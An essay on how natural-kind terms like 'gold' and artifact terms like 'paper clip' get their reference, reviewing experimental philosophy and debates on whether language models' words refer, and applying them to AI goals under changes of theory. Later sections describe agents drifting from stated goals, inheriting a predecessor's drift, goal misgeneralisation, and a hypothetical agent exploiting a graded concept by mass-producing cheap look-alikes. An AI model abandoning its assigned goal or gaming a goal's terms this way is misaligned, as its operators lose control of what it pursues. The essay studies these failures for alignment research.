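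Bloom suggested that "water" is a hybrid term, and that people treat water both as a natural kind with an essence and as something like an artifact with functions. If so, "water" is not very representative of natural-kind terms. People drink water, wash in it and put it in radiators, but most don't use gold in comparable ways every day. An agent told to fill a reservoir with water would need to know whether anyone was going to drink from it, much as the paper-clip agent needs to know what people do with paper.

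### One sense or two?

Malt asked about real liquids. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, instead presented Putnam's Twin Earth story, which concerns an imaginary liquid, and similar stories about gold and tigers to 600 people online. In half the versions, the thing on Twin Earth looked like the familiar kind but differed beneath the surface. In the other half, it also looked different. Participants could say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was a member in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, "not truly" a member at all. The table covers the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks.

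| Story | Is a member | Is not a member | Both, in different senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water, same appearance | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold, different appearance | 11% | 69% | 19% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Water, different appearance | 4% | 81% | 15% |

Only about a quarter of the people who read about the gold look-alike said that it simply isn't gold, the answer philosophers have usually expected. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people use two sets of criteria, one for how a thing looks and behaves and another for what causes it to look and behave that way. They compare "water" with "artist". People will say that a painter who cares only about money is an artist in one sense, but ultimately not a true artist.

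The figures are less damaging to Putnam than this suggests. The third option ends with the statement that the thing is ultimately not truly gold, so 94 per cent of the people in the gold condition chose an answer that does not count the look-alike as fully gold. Between 15 and 25 per cent also chose the third option when the thing had neither the right appearance nor the right structure, so some people will apparently accept that there is "a sense" in which almost anything belongs to a kind. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately on a seven-point scale. They mildly agreed with both (4.7 and 4.4, where 4 was neutral).

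The purpose of a question also changed the answers. Another 456 people heard either that a university had to give students water for a science practical or that a town had banned unapproved pools of water. Those told about the ban were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water. Tobia and colleagues found a similar effect with genetically modified salmon, both in 150 people online and in 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. In all these experiments, the context explained only roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the variation.

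Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, had already argued that natural-kind terms have a causal-historical reading and a descriptivist reading, and that the conversation determines which applies. One of their stories is about the catoblepas, a beast in old books with a very heavy head and a deadly gaze. No animal fits the description, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. People tended to reject "Catoblepas exist" and accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest". Both sentences are false on the descriptivist reading and true on the causal-historical one, so people seem to have switched readings between them. They may also have been trying to make sense of the second sentence, which presupposes that catoblepas exist. An agent told to protect catoblepas would have to protect wildebeest on the causal-historical reading, but would have nothing to protect on the descriptivist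 one.

Later work disagrees on whether there are two senses. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous? (2023)* reports an experiment in which 600 people read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. None of the three types of question confirmed the ambiguity view, and the answers fitted the view that only the underlying nature counts. The stories were much like those of Tobia and colleagues. The wording of the questions therefore probably explains a good deal of the disagreement, because an option that begins "There's a sense in which" encourages people to find such a sense.

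Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä reported three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), in which people considered both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing people were to apply the term to it.

An agent built to make gold would behave very differently depending on which of these results described its concept of gold. If only the underlying nature counts, a look-alike metal is worthless to the agent. If "gold" has two senses, the agent has to work out which one its builders meant. A graded concept could be the most dangerous of the three. Suppose the agent learns that a look-alike counts for six tenths as much as gold, and it can make the look-alike for a tenth of the cost. It would then get six times as much "gold" for its money by making only the look-alike.

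People also seem to think that a natural-kind term can change its reference through use. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann adapted Twin Earth into stories in which speakers constantly apply "water" or "salt" to a different kind. In two experiments, participants judged that the words had come to refer to the new kind. Koch and Wiegmann count this against Kripke's view. It is less of a problem for Devitt and Sterelny, who allow both the original naming and later contact with samples to help fix a term's reference. The gold agent could therefore end up with a different metal depending on whether it defers to the original samples or to present speakers.

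### Made for lemons, used for snails

In the experiments on artifacts, many of which Kelemen and Carey survey, the hidden fact is usually what the maker intended. When Lance Rips (1989) described an object that had the features of an umbrella but was meant by its creator to be a lampshade, adults judged it to be a lampshade. In other studies, adults refused to count a paper object as a shower cap even though it had the right shape, and they called an object a teapot if its maker meant it for brewing tea, even though someone used it to water flowers. Adults often give the maker's purpose more weight than an object's looks or present use.

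Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson (1992) found that people do not always classify an artifact by its intended function. They described an object that people manufacture and sell to carry passengers over water for work or recreation, which is what boats are for. But the object was a rubber sphere pulled by a team of dolphins, with a suction cup to hold it in place, and participants did not judge it to be a boat. Malt and Johnson concluded that intended function and physical form both matter, and that neither always overrides the other.

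Kelemen and Carey reply that people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object, rather than treating intended function as a definition, and that these participants may not have believed anybody would design a boat that way. This is plausible for the dolphins, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can explain away any failure by saying that people doubted the story. In 2004 Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman reported evidence against the theory. When people knew an object's physical structure and exactly what someone was doing with it, its design history had no further effect on what function they thought it had.

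Studies of children suggest that they acquire the idea of a designed purpose fairly late. Adee Matan and Susan Carey (2001) told children about an object that one character had made for eating dinner on. Before anyone had used it for that, another character threw it around in a park. The children were asked whether it was a plate or a frisbee. Six-year-olds, like adults, went by the maker's purpose. Four-year-olds chose at random in one study and did only slightly better in another, and many couldn't remember who had made the object or why. In half the trials, the objects had names that reveal their function, such as "shopping cart", which makes the younger children's few successes harder to interpret.

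Deborah Kelemen (1999) found the adult pattern at an earlier age. In her stories, someone successfully designed an object for a purpose such as squeezing lemons, and then somebody else used it to pick up snails. Asked what the object was "for", four- and five-year-olds, like adults, mostly gave the designer's purpose. In a later study with real objects, five-year-olds did so 72 per cent of the time. But in Tamsin German and Susan Johnson's first test (2002), more than half of the adults went by the designer's purpose on no more than half of the trials, although Kelemen and Carey suspect that the materials affected the result.

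In 2000, Susan Gelman and Bloom tested part of Bloom's proposal about makers' intentions. They showed people objects with familiar shapes and said either that someone had made them on purpose or that they had come about by accident. From the age of three, children were more likely to use names like "hat" or "belt" for the deliberate objects and to name a material, such as "clay", for the accidental ones.

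This fits Bloom's account, but someone who intends to make a hat usually also intends to make something for wearing, so the experiment can't separate the two intentions. German and Johnson came closer to separating them. The five-year-olds in their study let the designer rather than a later owner decide what an object was called, but did not reliably let the designer decide what it was for. This suggests that at least some children give makers authority over names before they understand much about design.

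### Like with like

Kelemen and Carey argue that both sorts of concept have an explanatory core, which is a hidden essence for natural kinds and intended function for artifacts. People assume that something inside a tiger causes its stripes and its behaviour. Similarly, the designer's intention explains why a coffee mug is closed at the bottom, open at the top and not made of ice. The mug can also hold pencils, but nobody made it for that purpose.

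The researchers accept two differences between natural kinds and artifacts. First, no science studies the true nature of telephones the way biology studies tigers. Second, adults may have no idea what makes gold look as it does, in which case their concept of gold contains only a placeholder for its essence, which later discoveries can fill in. They don't need a placeholder for cups, because they usually know what a cup is for.

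This is the best psychological support for expecting goals about gold and goals about paper clips to respond differently to science. People will correct themselves when a chemist tells them what gold is, but a chemist has nothing similar to tell them about paper clips. A historian, though, can tell them that a particular object isn't what they took it for, as when the "teapot" in a museum turns out to be a medicine jar. People defer to hidden facts in both cases, but the facts are about the nature of the substance for gold and about the object's past for artifacts.

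Kelemen and Carey also describe something close to an ontological shift in artifact concepts. A two-year-old may count a flower vase as a glass if someone drinks from it. As children come to understand design, they explain an object by what someone made it for, and their word "glass" comes to apply to different things. Kelemen and Carey call this a fairly weak case of conceptual change, but it comes from the learner's better understanding of makers, not from new discoveries about matter or new habits among users. An agent that began with a crude model of people could go through the same change and find that some of the objects it had stockpiled no longer counted.

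Few experiments have tested both sorts of term with the same question. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012), by James Genone and Tania Lombrozo, reports a similar comparison, between natural kinds and nominal kinds, which people create by definition or convention. In two experiments, both descriptions and causal history influenced judgments about what a concept referred to, and the two sorts of kind did not reliably differ. The same person often relied on both, so the mixed results did not come from some people using only descriptions and others using only causal history. Nominal kinds are not quite artifact kinds, but if artifact terms referred in a wholly different way, one would expect some sign of it in these results.

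In *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021) treat concepts such as table, triangle, dog and planet as one class. They confirmed that people distinguish properties that can support a general statement about a kind from properties that an individual merely happens to have. This is a similarity in how people organise what they know about these kinds, and the words for them could still get their reference in different ways. A more direct test of reference would give the same people look-alikes of gold and of paper clips, and vary the inner structure, the maker's purpose and the present use of each.

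### What speakers' answers can settle

In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students in Hong Kong and the United States tended to respond differently to one of Kripke's stories about names. Philosophers have argued ever since about what such results show. In *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, Hansen distinguishes negative projects, which use experiments to challenge how philosophers argue, from positive ones, which use them to develop theories of language.

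Some philosophers deny that ordinary people's intuitions have any bearing on semantics. Genoveva Martí made a narrower objection in 2009. When an experimenter asks what a character in a story is referring to with a name, participants give an opinion about reference, and people can be wrong about how they use their own words. Machery and colleagues replied the same year with a study in India, Mongolia and France, which found similar patterns whether they asked people about reference or about the truth of a sentence containing the name. That answers part of the objection, but judging a sentence in a questionnaire is not the same as using the name.

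In a later essay, Martí points out that experimenters deliberately avoid collecting carefully considered answers, and asks what philosophers should do with first reactions. The salmon experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the graduate students took longer over it than the online participants and showed the same effect of context, though they still took only about three and a half minutes.

Devitt accepts the complaint about intuitions but wants better experiments. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), he and Brian Porter argue that researchers should test theories of reference against usage, preferably by getting people to produce sentences of their own. When they did this for a biological kind term, they found both descriptive and causal-historical elements, so the mixture isn't just a product of asking people for their opinions about reference.

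Mallon, Machery and colleagues criticise "arguments from reference", which assume a theory of reference and derive a substantial philosophical conclusion from it. One such argument is that gold goals are safe because "gold" refers causally. If people's intuitions vary and philosophers have no other way to choose a theory, the assumed theory is unjustified. Someone who thinks the theory has other support, such as how well it explains successful communication, can resist this criticism.

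The dispute matters less for an AI that learns its terms from speakers, because it will learn their dispositions even if the correct theory of reference implies that many of them are mistaken. Variation between people is a practical problem for such an AI. Machery and colleagues later gave people in ten countries two stories, one about lemons that an explosion turned into something like oranges, and one about a liquid just like water but with a different chemical structure. Mazzuca and colleagues report that Indian and Indonesian participants relied more on hidden essences than Americans did for the lemons, but less for the water. People with more education relied more on hidden essences, especially for the water.

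Averaging the answers could make matters worse. Pam Corcoran (2018) asked people to rate whether look-alikes of water, gold and tigers belonged to those kinds. The mean rating fell near the middle of the scale, but individual answers clustered towards the two ends. An agent that learned the mean would conclude that the gold look-alike was about half gold, which hardly any of the people surveyed believed.

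## Reference and goals in present language models

Language models learn words from far more speakers than any questionnaire could reach. They are neural networks that predict how a text continues, and they underlie today's chatbots and many AI agents. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes three stages of training. The network first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. It then learns to follow instructions. Without this second stage, it might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Finally, developers adjust it using people's feedback on its answers.

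None of these stages gives the network a utility function over a fixed list of objects. Whatever goals it has come from dispositions left by training and from instructions in ordinary words, such as "order 5,000 paper clips". Such a model is unlikely to fail as Dai's robot did. It doesn't lose the term "paper clip" when it is trained on text about quarks, and its training text probably includes both the chemistry of 1900 and the physics that replaced it. It resembles the engineer who knows quantum mechanics but still designs clips with ordinary mechanics. But a system could keep using a word that refers to nothing. Do "gold" and "paper clip" refer when a model produces them, and if so, for the same reason?

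### Borrowing a word from the training text

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in this debate. Some philosophers and linguists think that models handle patterns of words without any meaning. Others accept that models capture relations between words, such as that a car is a vehicle, but not relations between words and the world. Those who think models' words do refer disagree about whether this is because a model's internal map of concepts has the same structure as the world, because chains of use connect the training text to the world, or because people have corrected the model in conversation. Søgaard combines internal structure with chains of use. He thinks that internal structure more naturally fixes what colour words refer to, and that chains of use more naturally fix what proper names refer to.

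Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for doubting that language models can refer to things. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It can imitate everything they say about coconuts, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word with the fruit. Bender and Koller think that a system trained only on text is in the same position.

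Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the words in a text have histories that link them to things. These histories may be enough to make a model's words refer, even if the model can't grasp them. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, recounts their example of Luke, who can use the name "Peano" to refer to the mathematician even though he has read only one sentence about him, which was false.

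Luke can presumably intend to use the name as the writer did, and Kripke required this intention of each new speaker. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but argues that Kripke required the intention only to connect new uses of a word with old ones. People who already know a word mostly use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Something must make the connection when they first learn the word, and Koch says that in a model the design does this, because developers build the model to use words as the training texts do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the stricter view that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to defer to other speakers.

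Koch's answer is plausible for the first stage of training but less so for the last, when developers reward answers that people prefer. If people consistently preferred answers that counted magnetic strips as paper clips, the model's usage would diverge from that of its training texts, even though nobody had decided to change the term's meaning. Koch accepts that developers could train a system to depart from human usage.

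Even if he is right, this kind of reference has little to do with goals. A library contains the word "gold" thousands of times but has no goal of obtaining gold. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even an n-gram model, which only records which words tend to follow short sequences of other words, produces meaningful text.

### From "gold" to "paper clip"

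Koch extends his argument from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. Such a term applies to whatever has a certain relation to actual samples, as "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Koch's examples include "gold", "jade", and social terms such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). He doesn't discuss words for tools or devices, but he follows Sally Haslanger in holding that samples can fix a term's reference wherever they belong to a relatively objective type. Whether "paper clip" is a paradigm term therefore depends on whether paper clips belong to such a type, which returns us to the dispute between Kornblith and Marconi.

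Koch's argument concerns how a word passes from one user to the next, so it may not need an answer. Kripke allowed that a description can fix a word's reference at the start. If an inventor fixed the reference of "paper clip" by describing the object, the term could still pass into the training text and then into a model. The model would then be like Thomasson's outsiders, who can talk about toasters without a correct idea of them because the makers have one. On this account, the immediate reason that "gold" and "paper clip" both refer is that a model took them from people whose words already referred. The only difference is that the chain for "gold" ends at a metal and the chain for "paper clip" ends at the makers' concepts.

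The case is harder if every user of an artifact term has to associate the right description with it. Koch grants that a model trained only on text would struggle to tell which facts about Barack Obama belong to the meaning of his name. It would have the same trouble with "paper clip". Its training text probably mentions that clips hold paper, that Norwegians wore them during the German occupation, and that an imaginary AI turns everything into them. A dictionary would help only if the model gave it more weight than the other texts.

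Artifact terms may be easier for a model to introduce than natural-kind terms. A system that works only with text can't point at a sample, so it can't introduce a natural-kind term the way Kripke describes. Koch notes that it could introduce a name by giving a description, and the inventor of a new fastener may need little more than a description to name it. Thomasson would add that someone must also intend to make the fastener and largely succeed.

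### What a word's history leaves open

Ostertag doubts that a word's history can fully determine what it refers to. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since only H2O was present when people on Earth used it. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present. The same problem arises for both running examples. Electrons were present whenever people called a piece of gold "gold", and steel wire was usually present when they called something a "paper clip".

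One could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" more strictly. Ostertag replies that speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right uses, and that even chemists vary in how strictly they use the word. He quotes Michael Weisberg's example of a chemist who asks for warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature. Ordinary water will do for that, but an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes may require something more exact. Paper clips have no comparable experts, except perhaps the people who make them. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

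His argument succeeds against an appeal to history alone, but a model also learns patterns of use. People write that they breathe oxygen and drink water, and that silver is a metal but isn't gold. A model that reproduces these patterns can distinguish candidate referents that were always present together. This supports something like Søgaard's combined view, in which the chain of use connects a word to a part of the world and the model's internal structure helps pick out one thing in that part.

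### Training in place of a baptism

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) adapts the causal-historical theory to machines that don't point or intend. Its example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that classifies a loan applicant named Lucie as "high risk". Programmers train the system on old cases they have labelled by hand, and a scoring rule rewards it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training takes the place of a baptism and connects the system's output to the property of being high risk.

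Suppose that the programmer wrongly labels three applicants as high risk. The output might then represent being high risk, or being either high risk or one of those three people. Which it represents depends on whether training connects the system to the property that the labelled cases actually share or to the one that the labeller had in mind. Similarly, if three photographs in a set labelled "gold" show pyrite, the labeller still meant gold, even though not everything photographed is gold. With paper clips, the labeller's intention would matter even if every label were correct, because ordinary clips share both a shape and a purpose, and the label could refer to either.

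The scoring rule can also matter. Cappelen and Dever compare two common rules for a case that really is high risk. If the system lowers its estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score but by 50 per cent under log loss. The two rules therefore encourage different patterns of error, so on this theory they may lead otherwise similar systems to represent different properties.

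To choose between such interpretations, Cappelen and Dever ask which one would give the system's users the most knowledge. This test is sensible for reading a credit report but poor for predicting what an agent will pursue. On their account, what SmartCredit's output means can depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators, even though that policy doesn't alter any of the system's calculations.

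Their closest case to an ontological shift is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might correct its trainers' mistakes, or separate distinct conditions that "cancer" lumps together and start to track a medically better category. It might also drift towards a useless pattern in blood chemistry. They think it plausible that many such questions have no predetermined answer and will depend on how people decide to interpret these systems. An agent told to reduce cancer couldn't wait for that decision, because its next action would already favour one interpretation. A paper-clip detector could also correct mistakes or go astray, but it is hard to see what a scientifically better category of paper clip would be.

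### What training selected a state to track

According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), reference looks too thin if it is only a link from a model's output, through its training data, to an object. The paper discusses a stricter account by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. On this account, a model's internal state must carry information about the thing it represents through suitable causal links, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection. Philosophers call such accounts teleosemantic because they explain meaning in terms of purpose.

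A car's fuel gauge shows why the second condition matters. The needle's position carries information about both the fuel in the tank and how far the car has travelled since its last refill. It represents the fuel because engineers designed the gauge to track fuel, which is also why a stuck needle misrepresents the level.

Training a language model preserves whatever settings reduce its error. In the first stage, this is the error in predicting the next word, so an internal state connected with "gold" may function only to predict what people write. Feedback could change this if people reward true claims about gold and penalise false ones. On this account, "paper clip" might even be better connected to the world than "gold", because most people can judge claims about paper clips from their own experience but would have to look up many claims about gold in another text.

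Søgaard objects to any view on which feedback determines whether a model's words refer. Suppose developers make two copies of a model and put one through feedback training, which changes nothing because the model was already as good as it could be. The copies are still identical, but on such a view only the trained copy's words would refer. This is less absurd than it sounds if one accepts Putnam's conclusion about Twin Earth, but whether a copy's words refer would have no effect on what it does.

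Another difficulty is that we may know what training rewarded without knowing what the system tracks. Cappelen and Dever describe a program that first learns to predict which borrowers will default. Its developer then scores it by how much money its mistakes cost, and finally by the bank's overall financial health. The bank prospers, but the developer no longer knows what the program looks for in an application. Saying that it looks for loans that improve the bank's finances explains why training favoured whatever property the program detects, but doesn't identify that property. Similarly, a factory's operators could reward an agent for profitable paper clips without knowing what the agent treats as a paper clip.

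### A goal inside an artifact

AI systems are themselves artifacts. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's view that artifacts, unlike living things, get their ends from outside. An oak grows because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on because people make and use it for that. If the bed burns, it does so because it is made of wood. Fourie argues that people similarly impose ends on an AI system through its design, training and deployment. The ends they impose on the trained model may conflict with those they impose on the service that uses it.

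If Fourie is right, even the gold agent's goal resembles the function of an artifact. "Gold" may keep its reference, but the system exists to find gold only because people made it and use it for that. A mining company's gold detector could become a smuggling detector in a customs office without any change to its program. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a view that an artifact's kind depends on its function together with other features, such as its principle of operation. On that view, moving the detector to customs would change one feature that determines its kind, its function, while leaving its principle of operation the same.

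But an AI, unlike a bed, can pursue the wrong end. Fourie reviews research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than what training rewarded. In another problem, ontological reward misspecification, the reward and the designers' true aim use different properties to represent the same concept. For example, the reward might identify paper clips by their shape when the designers care about their ability to hold paper. Both problems can occur while the system's model of the world stays the same. Knowing what end people imposed on an AI therefore isn't enough to predict what it will do.

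### Measurements of models' concepts

Researchers can measure how models classify things without first deciding whether the models' words refer. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with human data from three classic studies. One, by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, covers 449 items in 18 categories. It records how typical each item seemed to people and how certain they were that it belonged to its category. A dress, for example, is typical clothing, while a sticking plaster is much less typical.

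A model could match these typicality ratings perfectly without treating gold and paper clips as people do in Keil's and Putnam's stories. The ratings measure how representative each member of a category seems, while the stories test whether something stays in its category when its appearance or inner structure changes. Asking models about Keil's raccoon would not settle the question either, because their training text may well contain the story and the usual answer. A better test would make the same sort of change to unfamiliar animals and devices.

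The choice of test words can also bias the comparison. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, reports that its vocabulary retained 87.1 per cent of natural kinds but only 62.1 per cent of artifacts. This 25-point gap reflects the word list rather than how models behave. The list came from a database of word associations, whose compilers had added words that people often gave as responses. The gap is still 18.5 points among single-word concepts, so multi-word terms explain only about a quarter of it. A study based on such a list would probably include "gold" and leave out many ordinary devices, perhaps including the paper clip.

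### Drifting from a stated goal

Other studies measure whether an agent keeps working towards the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when it faces competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means. The study measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. All the tested agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and they were under pressure to abandon the goal.

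Later agents did better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents were good at keeping to this goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

Drift of this kind differs from an ontological shift, in which an agent may pursue its goal as hard as ever but no longer have a clear way to apply the goal's terms. In the trading task, an agent that drifts stops pursuing profit, but what counts as profit stays the same. Neither study changes the theory in which the agent understands its goal, so their results can't show whether goals about gold survive new physics better than goals about paper clips.

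From outside, however, the two problems could look the same. An agent that starts to make clips too small to hold paper may have given up the goal or adopted a looser idea of a paper clip. The inherited drift suggests one way its idea could loosen, since an agent that reads a predecessor's records might copy the predecessor's loose use of a term as well as its choices.

### A test across a change of theory

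A direct test would give agents matching goals about a natural kind and an artifact, then change the science or the social practice around them. The terms would have to be invented, so that the agents couldn't rely on what they had read about gold. "Velm", for example, might be a grey metal that the agent knows from samples, and a "tresset" a small wire device that people use to hold leaves together. The agent would have to produce as much velm, or as many tressets, as it could in a simulated world. After a long stretch of work, it would learn one of the following:

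| Change | Agent making velm | Agent making tressets |
|---|---|---|
| Finer physics | Velm atoms have parts | The atoms in the wire have parts |
| A split | The samples are two different metals | Two workshops made the samples for different purposes |
| New practice | Traders sell an alloy as velm | People wear tressets as jewellery |
| None (control) | Unrelated news of the same length | Unrelated news of the same length |

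The control runs would separate ordinary drift from the effect of the new physics. Suppose an agent's output starts at 95 per cent correct, then falls to 90 per cent in the control runs and 75 per cent in the runs that introduce the new physics. The new physics would then account for 15 of the 20 points lost in those runs. If goals about artifacts are more fragile under scientific change, the loss due to the new physics should be larger for tressets than for velm.

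Researchers would also need to make doubtful cases equally easy to produce and equally plentiful for both goals. Otherwise, the tresset agent might do worse only because it can make millions of tiny copies. Before and after the change, they should ask each agent what counts as velm or a tresset and check whether its output fits its answer. This would help distinguish an agent that has reinterpreted its goal from one that has dropped it. They should also instruct some agents to defer to the samples or to users, since deference may matter more than the kind of term.

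An agent might treat this invented physics as a game, and reading about it would not change its training. In a more demanding version, researchers would therefore train a model only on texts from before 1900, give it goals about gold and paper clips, and then continue its training with twentieth-century physics. They could then ask it to choose between ordinary gold and gold-198, and between clips that hold paper and clips that don't.
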